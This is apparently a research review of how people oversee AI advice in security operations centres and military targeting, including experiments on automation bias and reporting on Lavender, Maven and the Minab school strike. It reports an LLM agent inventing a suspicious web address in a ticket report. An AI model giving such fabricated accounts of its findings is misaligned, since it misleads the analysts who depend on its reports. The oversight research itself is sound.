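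The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances (83 per cent). They explained 57 of those 60 decisions, but only 22 of the explanations (39 per cent) identified the actual cause. This gap varied by case. All 12 analysts recognised that a scheduled vulnerability scan was harmless, and eight could say why. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about developers' network traffic, but only one correctly explained that a firewall rule allowed the traffic.

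Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the centre's equipment database. The best performers compared several log fields with that database, while weaker analysts often relied on a single field or on what seemed normal.

This was a small study at one centre, and judging the explanations was partly subjective. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but described it poorly. The answer key is also unclear about one case of Windows connectivity traffic, which the paper lists as a false alarm but describes in a footnote as a true alarm.

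Even so, the results suggest that an analyst's signature under an AI's rationale is weak evidence that the rationale is correct. Suppose an AI dismisses the 3 a.m. login because the source address supposedly belongs to a backup server. The analyst knows about the maintenance, agrees that the login was harmless and signs. The verdict is right, but the centre now has a signed record that the address is safe. A colleague may rely on that record when an intruder uses the same address a month later.

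Analysts may be better at recognising a correct explanation than at writing one, but the study did not test this. A centre could avoid relying on that ability by asking analysts to record which log entry or schedule they checked and what it showed, rather than to approve the whole rationale. A reviewer could then repeat the check.

### Tools that supply context

If analysts have trouble finding information they already have access to, a tool that finds it for them may help more than one that explains a model. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, first watched five junior analysts at a commercial centre carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts almost always looked at the behaviour of the computer involved, but they considered what the detection rule was meant to catch, or looked for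 related alerts, in only about half of the investigations.

The researchers then built an alert investigation support system, which divides the evidence into four tabs: the rule's relevance, related alerts, the behaviour of the computer, and signs of an attack. It fills in some details automatically and offers ready-made searches for others. Analysts can tick off what they have checked, but the system does not tell them whether the alert is an attack.

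About a year later, four other junior analysts used the system in 36 investigations of alerts from the first study. When the alert came from an attack, they always examined the rule and related alerts, whereas analysts in the first study examined the rule 80 per cent of the time and related alerts half the time. They also needed a median of 5.5 steps, down from 8. For harmless alerts, there was no evidence that they needed fewer steps, and they sometimes kept collecting evidence after they had enough to close the case.

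The two groups of analysts, all interns with about three months' experience, worked a year apart, and Kersten and colleagues did not assign them at random. The researchers also did not compare the accuracy of the groups' decisions. However, they cite their own earlier evaluation, in which following the same four-part process raised junior analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167 per cent. An analyst who is right 60 per cent of the time would then be right 80 per cent of the time. More complete evidence therefore plausibly leads to better decisions, but this has not yet been shown with the new tool.

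*ContextBuddy* (2025), from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, also directs users to relevant context, here for network intrusion alerts. Among 13 non-experts, accuracy rose from 65.4 per cent without the tool to 86.5 per cent with it, and the time needed to validate an alert fell by 24 per cent. The tool also displays some SHAP evidence but does not recommend a verdict, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from people simply accepting the AI's answer.

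Both tools mainly supply context instead of explaining a model. They can still mislead, because choosing what to show is a kind of advice. If a tool never suggests checking the maintenance schedule, an analyst who has completed every check it does suggest may feel more certain about the 3 a.m. login than one who searched without help. Neither study included cases in which the tool left out the decisive record, so neither shows whether analysts would look beyond what the tool offered.

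### Language-model assistants in live centres

CSIRO also studied how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire's centres in Ireland and Canada used GPT-4 over ten months. Knowles (2025) reports in *AI helps cybersecurity analysts focus on complex threats, study shows* that only 4 per cent of their requests asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Most asked for evidence or context. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports a total of 3,090 queries, of which 31 per cent were about understanding or writing computer commands and 22 per cent were about writing or editing text.

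The CSIRO researchers see this as a sign that analysts kept the final judgement for themselves. That is a reasonable reading of the analysts' questions, but it doesn't show how they used the answers. If GPT-4 describes a malicious command as a routine backup, an analyst who never asks it for a verdict can still reach the wrong one. The published results include no measure of accuracy, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

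*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a newer study, compares a language-model agent's reports with what analysts finally filed. Six analysts at the university centre used the agent on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91 per cent of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent. In many tickets, therefore, they accepted the agent's evidence but drew their own conclusion.

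The analysts used the agent much more once they could check its evidence. In the first four weeks, they used it on 1.4 per cent of the centre's tickets. Use began to rise after the researchers added screenshots of the source data, and reached 48 per cent in the last four weeks. Other changes during the trial, including new instructions for the agent, may also have contributed.

The analysts also had knowledge that was not in any database available to the agent. The agent labelled 40 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is common at a university where students run their own devices.

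The analysts caught some clear errors. In one report, the agent had invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. In another, the agent treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer under investigation. But nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the number of errors the analysts missed is unknown.

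The analysts may have missed some of the agent's errors. Whenever they flatly disagreed with the agent, it had labelled something malicious that they considered harmless. The published counts imply that they agreed with all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, but this kind of verdict made analysts less careful in Bono's trial. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found similar concerns in interviews with 25 practitioners, where the main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance.

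The three most frequent users estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30 to 50 per cent of their time, but the trial did not measure a baseline. The users chose which tickets to give the agent, so it may have received the easier ones. By the end, one analyst no longer worked on tickets without it. This shows how useful the agent had become, but the centre would need to know whether this analyst could still find an attack that the agent missed.

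| Study | Working analysts? | Wrong AI advice included? | Effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Yes, 167 | Yes, planted | Attacks labelled harmless: 83% caught without AI, 54% with it. Harmless emails labelled malicious: no significant change |
| Rajhans | 12 of 24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Suh and colleagues | People similar to the intended users, number unknown | Not controlled | Not measured |
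| Moosmann and colleagues | Yes, 12 | No AI | Does not apply |
| Kersten and colleagues | Yes, 4 with the tool and 5 without | No verdicts given | Not measured |
| *ContextBuddy* | No, 13 non-experts | No verdicts given | Not measured; accuracy rose |
| CSIRO trial, reported by Knowles | Yes, 45 | Not reported | Not measured |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | Yes, 6 | Yes, the agent's own errors | Some caught; number missed unknown |

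### How far the results apply to military operators

Military and civilian defenders sort alerts from similar software, read similar logs and face many of the same attack methods. Bono's results are therefore relevant to a military centre that handles phishing reports, and the centre could repeat the trial by planting errors in its own queue.

The resemblance is weaker for cyber protection teams, which may have to defend a network they have never seen. The university analysts could dismiss the tunnels because they knew what their students usually did. A visiting team would lack this knowledge and depend more on source data and on the people who run the network. A skilled enemy would also try to make an attack look routine, so the AI's wrong verdicts could come with more convincing evidence than Bono's borrowed rationales.

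Direct evidence from military analysts is scarce. The literature review by Moosmann and colleagues mentions a simulation with 30 professional analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory. The simulation measured how well the analysts sorted alarms, but not whether they could explain their decisions.

None of the studies above included offensive cyber operators, and public evidence on them is thin or absent. An offensive planner might see an AI report that no hospital depends on a certain server, which is reassuring in much the same way as a "harmless" verdict on an email. Bono's results suggest that the planner might then search less thoroughly for a dependency. But Bono's analysts spent less than a minute on the average email, whereas a planner may have weeks to investigate a target. An exercise on a simulated network could test whether planners use that time to find hidden dependencies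 deliberately left out of the AI's report.

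## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Experiments with soldiers and cadets have mostly found that participants were reluctant to follow an AI, although critics of military AI often worry that soldiers will approve whatever it recommends. But in two of the three main experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Reluctance is good for oversight only if people are more reluctant when the AI is wrong, and published summaries of the largest experiment report how often people approved strikes but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

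### Strike approvals in *Black Box Warfare*

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

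The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan for a study in which participants would read simulated scenarios and assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of the AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

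In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily if a decision-support system, and not a human intelligence officer, had supplied the information. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract makes the more cautious claim that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion to the AI and led to more thoughtful evaluations of its recommendations.

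These features appear to have been source data. A commenter on Schneier's post describes the strike scenarios in the second experiment as having "three points of source data". In a real system, these might be an intercepted call, a drone image and an informer's report. The finding is therefore little evidence about feature attribution or counterfactuals. It concerns the kind of explanation that commanders have the most legal reason to want.

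The same reader reports that approval of strikes was higher among people who were vengeful towards the adversary, male or politically conservative. Two officers given the same evidence and explanation could therefore decide differently because one was more vengeful, and better information about the AI would not remove that difference.

#### Why people might trust the AI less when more is at stake

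The larger gap at high collateral damage could reflect a special dislike of letting machines make grave decisions. But it could also result from a small, constant difference in how reliable people think the two sources are.

Let *p* be the chance that the target is genuine. Let *B* be the net benefit of striking a genuine target, after subtracting the harm to civilians, and *H* the harm of striking a wrong one. Approving the strike has a positive expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or

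*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent. If *H* and *B* are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the officer approves strikes recommended by either source. Higher collateral damage lowers *B* and raises *H*. If *H* becomes four times *B*, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and the officer approves only the strikes that human analysts recommend. This creates a gap in approval between the two sources, although the officer's opinion of the AI has not changed.

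This account would also explain why source data narrowed the gap, since an officer who can read the evidence has less need to rely on a general impression of the source. If it is right, the participants behaved sensibly, although the calculation leaves out the legal rule against excessive civilian harm. It is only one possible explanation, because a real dislike of algorithms would produce much the same pattern.

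#### What higher approval leaves out

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any wrong recommendations or a score for rejecting them, so they don't show whether source data improved oversight. In a hypothetical case where the AI nominates 100 targets, 90 of them genuine, and source data raises approvals from 60 to 70, the additional approvals could be of genuine targets or false ones.

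| | Without source data | With source data, same judgement | With source data, better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets approved | 54 of 90 | 63 of 90 | 68 of 90 |
| Wrong targets approved | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All approvals | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Approvals rise equally in both columns with source data, but participants reject more of the wrong targets only in the last column. Counting only approvals cannot distinguish the two results.

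The gap between the two approval rates could also have closed because source data made participants more doubtful about strikes recommended by human officers, without making anyone trust the AI more. That might also be a good result, because human recommendations can rest on limited intelligence too.

A preference for human sources also does not rule out automation bias. If the participants without source data in the table had approved 70 of 100 nominations from human analysts, compared with 60 from the AI, they would show algorithm aversion but still have approved six of the AI's ten errors. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this context, and stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. The result counts against the claim that soldiers defer to an AI because it is a machine, but it does not establish whether they would catch its mistakes.

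The effect of the explanation itself is also uncertain. The reader's account suggests that the source data appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the conclusion that the data reduced aversion depends on comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in experience or in what had recently happened in the war. Randomly assigning people within one experiment to see or not see the source data would remove this problem.

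The replica would suit a direct test of oversight. The researchers could make one of the three items contradict the recommendation, for example by showing a drone image taken before the suspected launcher left the site. They could then compare the share of participants who rejected the strike with the share among people who saw only the recommendation. A harder version would leave out the contradictory item and let participants ask for more evidence, since an officer who sees three supporting reports cannot tell whether the system omitted a fourth that contradicted them.

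Workload is also likely to differ in war. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI generates 50 in a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 50 nominations would take more than eight hours. People who know that researchers are studying their judgement may also take more care than they would on an ordinary shift, which could partly explain why the results differ from press reports of very rapid approvals in Gaza.

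### Aircraft identification at West Point

An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point did include wrong advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. The pictures hid some of the features partly or completely.

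The cadets first gave their own answer. They then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In one of the nine conditions, they received no advice. The advice was right in four of the others and wrong in the other four. The researchers assigned the conditions at random.

The comparison group came from an earlier survey, which used the same task in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed only the easier aircraft, for which participants could check the answer against a guide.

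| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

#### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9 per cent appears to be a share of all easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft each, which makes 1,180 trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. That gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. Including trials where the AI was right would roughly halve the apparent rate of automation bias, since those trials had no wrong advice to follow. The 3.9 per cent therefore probably understates the chance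 that a cadet would follow wrong advice when given it.

The adjusted estimates are more useful for oversight. They come from a regression on 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Cadets changed to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12), and civilians about 18 per cent of the time (15 to 21).

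The rejection figures are much harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" amount to nearly 90 per cent of those trials. Cadets are very unlikely to have overruled right advice that often. More plausibly, most had already given the right answer, heard the AI agree and left their answer alone, which Kahn and colleagues counted as a failure to follow the advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore do not support their conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

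#### What the cadets responded to

No participant saw an explanation of the advice. The experiment varied a sentence about the adviser, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the one still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). The paper's summary statistics show overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the ratio between the conditions is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Civilians changed their answers more often than cadets, but the sentence about the adviser hardly affected how often they did so.

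Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but that is doubtful because the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. A cadet who believed the sentence would have trusted the tested adviser more without good reason. In practice, it is reasonable to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests, if the tests resemble the present task. But the result also suggests that a supplier's unjustified assurance could change what officers do, even if nothing else on the screen changes.

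The sentence is close to what Wood thinks operators need. The experiment shows that cadets use such information, but not that it helps them catch errors. A test of that would need a true sentence.

#### Whether training explains the difference

Before any advice arrived, the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. But in the regression, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and the difference between the groups remained after allowing for those scores.

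Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may have made cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. Their data give the idea limited support. Cadets knew more about AI and had more experience with it, but neither knowledge nor experience predicted automation bias. The groups also differed in nationality and survey year, and the army had selected and trained only one of them. Any of these differences could matter. A better test would assign some cadets to a course on AI errors and others to a different course, then give both groups the same task.

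The cadets did think less highly of AI than the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, whereas civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points. Such doubt might protect against automation bias in general, but an operator also needs to know which outputs to doubt.

Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the researchers could not test what happens when an AI fails to raise an alarm and the person therefore does nothing. This failure may be the more dangerous one in a security operations centre that relies on AI to filter its alerts.

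### Labels on an Australian gunsight

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in which people saw an AI's output while deciding whether to fire. The 81 participants were cadets and trainee officers from the army, navy and air force. Each acted as the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

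Each clip showed a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object. Half the clips used a rifle or a camera, and the rest a gun or a phone. The person's clothing or sex also varied. Some clips had text labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong. Other clips had no labels. The labels made no difference to the decisions of the 54 people who saw clear footage, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 people.

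The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The report gives these percentages for the clips with the rifle and camera, but they average to its success rates for all the clips, so they probably cover both series. Only 27 people were in the blurred condition, so the differences there could easily be due to chance. In either condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect of several percentage points.

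#### Shooting people with cameras

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing, but their statistical model suggests the opposite. It estimates that in clear footage with an incorrect label, participants correctly shot a person in military clothing with a rifle 94 per cent of the time, but correctly held their fire only 32 per cent of the time when the same person had a camera. In blurred footage, they held their fire about 20 per cent of the time.

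The conclusion about hesitation relies on two other figures for clear footage, 96.1 per cent for holding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting. The researchers interpret these as how often participants chose each action when it was correct, but that interpretation is inconsistent with the model. The figures are consistent if they are instead the percentage of participants' own decisions to hold fire or shoot that were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots were at people who posed no threat.

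The camera's unusual shape probably explains most of these mistakes. The researchers chose the camera because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects. A correct label could therefore have told gunners something they did not know, but the labels as a whole made no detectable difference. This is a concern for oversight, because people who ignore an AI to avoid its errors also lose its help when they are the ones mistaken.

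Ignoring these labels was nevertheless reasonable. Half of them were wrong, so a participant who obeyed every label would have been right only about half the time, which is worse than participants did by looking for themselves. Many said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which they think may have led some to disregard the labels altogether. They suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, so that ignoring them would make participants less accurate.

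Participants' accounts of how the labels influenced them do not match their choices. With blurred footage, participants described the labels as a positive influence in 38 per cent of responses after correct labels and as a negative influence in 45 per cent of responses after incorrect ones, but the analysis of their choices found no reliable influence. Their confidence was also high after wrong decisions, and higher overall with blurred footage than with clear footage.

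The clips were simple and slow. Some participants felt no urgency, and they could see the people and objects of interest clearly enough to rely on their own eyes. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer what they perceive directly to information from an unfamiliar system. This preference would do much less to protect a targeting officer who sees the target only through the system's own display.

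### Earlier trials of agent transparency

The labels and advisers in the West Point and Australian experiments gave no reasons. A decade earlier, the US Army Research Laboratory had tested agents that did, in trials based on the three-level agent transparency model. Those agents were much simpler than today's, but researchers deliberately planted errors in both of the trials described below.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. The agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants performed better as the display moved up the levels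 of the model. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

This is encouraging because the participants had a fact that the agent lacked. If a display shows that the agent chose the fastest route, an operator who knows that the commander wants to avoid a certain village can see why the plan is wrong.

More detailed explanations did not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with their command. An agent suggested route changes and was right about two thirds of the time. Some participants saw no reasons for its suggestions, some saw its reasoning, and others saw its reasoning in more detail. Access to the reasoning improved performance and reduced automation bias, but with the additional detail,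 performance fell and automation bias rose again.

The likely cause is that the participants had other tasks to do. A gunner or convoy leader who has to read a longer message while scanning the road may give up checking and accept the suggestion. If so, the best amount of explanation depends on how busy the operator is, and a test in a quiet room could lead designers to show too much explanation.

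### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What accompanied the AI's output | Wrong advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Apparently source data in the second experiment | Not mentioned in the summaries | AI-sourced strikes won less approval; more detail narrowed the gap |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | A sentence on the adviser's testing | About half | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians |
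| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 cadets and trainee officers | Nothing; the labels were the output | Half of the labels | Labels had no significant effect |
| Mercado and colleagues | People directing simulated vehicles | Plan, reasoning and predictions | Three in eight | Performance improved with transparency |
| Wright and colleagues | People guiding a simulated convoy | None, some or more of the agent's reasoning | About one in three | Some reasoning reduced automation bias; more increased it |

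The clearest conflict between the experiments is that the Israeli participants cared whether advice came from a machine and the West Point cadets did not. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, so it mattered little who advised them. Someone approving a strike from an intelligence summary cannot look at the target and has to decide how far to trust whoever wrote the summary. The strike scenarios also involved civilian deaths, while the aircraft experiment did not mention any victims of a misidentification.

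The samples also differed, since serving personnel in a country at war may have formed opinions about targeting systems that cadets have not. So did the measures. The Israeli experiments recorded approval of a strike, which depends partly on how willing a person is to use force, whereas the West Point experiment recorded changes to an answer that was either right or wrong. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed without an experiment that varies them separately.

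The cadets' results also conflict with Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing product, in which "harmless" labels led professional analysts to miss attacks. Cadets seldom gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. However, they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while the analysts saw the AI's verdict from the start. Experiments with civilians suggest that committing to an answer first can reduce automation bias, so the difference in results is not good evidence that soldiers are more vigilant than analysts.

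The analysts also knew that the product was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the West Point and Australian experiments was no better than a coin toss, so soldiers may be much less careful with a fielded system that is nearly always right. Tests with military users therefore need rare errors and long sessions, although this makes them slower and more expensive.

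Too little trust can also do harm. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* warns that distrust of AI can slow target approval and so create the weaknesses the technology was meant to remove. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew, they say, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. Wood blames poor teamwork for the same disaster. Either way, an army that trained its people only to resist AI advice would leave them exposed to such mistakes.

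None of these experiments involved a cyber operation. An offensive planner has to judge a server from reports, so the planner's position is more like that of the Israeli participants than that of the cadets. The experiments give some reason to expect that source data would make the planner more willing to accept an AI's nomination. They don't show whether the planner would notice that one of the reports was out of date.

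## What is known from AI systems used in war

Most of the public evidence on how officers use AI targeting systems comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. To judge the oversight in either war, an outsider would need to know what information came with a recommendation, how long people spent reviewing it, who could refuse it and what record they kept. Governments have answered these questions only in general terms. Much of the detail comes from officials and soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

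### Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for the Israeli army to attack. Lavender deals with people, and the army disputes what it does. The best-known account is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They also said that a sample check had found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

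These officers said that early in the war the army did not require them to find out why Lavender had nominated someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each nomination, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch very few mistakes. It would not have revealed, for example, if Lavender had misidentified a male taxi driver as a courier.

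The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts Abraham's account of what Lavender does. The directives are easier to reconcile with the reported 20-second reviews, since officers under pressure may not carry out the examination that a directive requires.

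Later accounts by defenders of the army's practice also dispute that human approval was a rubber stamp. They describe a "target room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets before a commander decides. Several people could therefore refuse a target, at least in principle. The defenders and Abraham's sources may be describing different targets, because his sources were talking mainly about suspected low-ranking militants.

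The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, so it doesn't establish how long reviews took across the army or throughout the war. The obvious way to rebut it would be to publish review times or the number of nominations officers refused, but the army has published neither.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. A Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said it replaced "eight or nine systems" and let commanders click to identify a target and choose the forces to attack it. This saves time, but an officer who consults only one screen may lose the chance to notice that two systems disagree.

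The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning of the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can help staff choose munitions and calculate how much fuel a mission needs. These functions help an officer act on a suggested target but give no reason to believe that the suggestion is correct. The two accounts do not establish whether reviewers also saw the evidence behind each target and the date of that evidence.

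Maven also drew on Claude, Anthropic's language model, but the reports disagree about what Claude did. According to Albergotti, it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference affects what an operator would have to check. An operator reading a summary needs links to the original documents because the summary may omit an important one, while an operator reviewing a suggested target also needs evidence that the site is military.

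Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that legal advisers review nominated targets and that a three-star commander usually approves them. Albergotti's sources described another human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. So people could have refused a target at several points. Cooper also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but he did not say how much of the saved time went into checking.

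### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

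#### What officials have found or admitted

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and called the school "clearly identifiable". *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reported this in September. At that time, the US government had not directly accepted blame or released the findings of its own investigation. The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October.

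American officials have admitted little else. President Trump said "it is possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", referring to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). Even if Cooper is right, a school does not become a military target just because it is beside military buildings.

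#### What journalists have reported

People briefed on the preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had supplied the data and labelled the building as military. The building had once been part of a naval base, but a fence had separated it from the base by 2016.

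Later reports described two missed chances to correct the label. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged the old intelligence for staff to verify again. They said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

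#### The disputed part played by AI

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. In October, Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger role. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

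These accounts are compatible, since people may have left a wrong label in the database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and other people may have trusted it. If so, the software did not create the error but may have made it look like a new finding. This remains a hypothesis because the Pentagon has not published what Maven displayed or how officers responded.

The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, according to The New York Times. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Officers could similarly assume that somebody has already checked a target because AI software recommended it.

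#### Whether source data could have exposed the error

Whether the source data would have exposed the mistake depends on which data an officer saw. The database label was source data in the ordinary sense, and it was wrong, but other information could have revealed the error.

| Information | Would it have cast doubt on the target? | What reporters say happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The database label | No, it described a military site | Central Command received it |
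| Alerts that the intelligence was old | Yes, but without identifying a school | Commanders bypassed them |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Yes | It stayed in a separate tool |
| Recent satellite images | Yes: public entrances, a sports field and painted walls | Unclear whether anyone compared them with older images before the strike |
| The school's website | Yes | It was public, but the target record did not reflect it |

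The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the public evidence in the last row. An officer who saw the site's old and new images side by side would have had good reason to stop.

If Maven recommended the building because the database listed it as a Guard Corps facility, a faithful explanation would only have repeated that listing, which supported the attack. Officers needed evidence from outside the database to check the listing.

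The bypassed alerts make it harder to argue that better displays would prevent such strikes. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had a valid reason for doubt and went ahead anyway. They may have done so because the alerts were too common to be informative, since analysts had been unable to update all the records before the war. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning about old data, for example, the warning would not single out the school. A warning that someone had built a playground on the site since the last review would single it out, but even a specific warning works only if commanders have the time and willingness to act on it.

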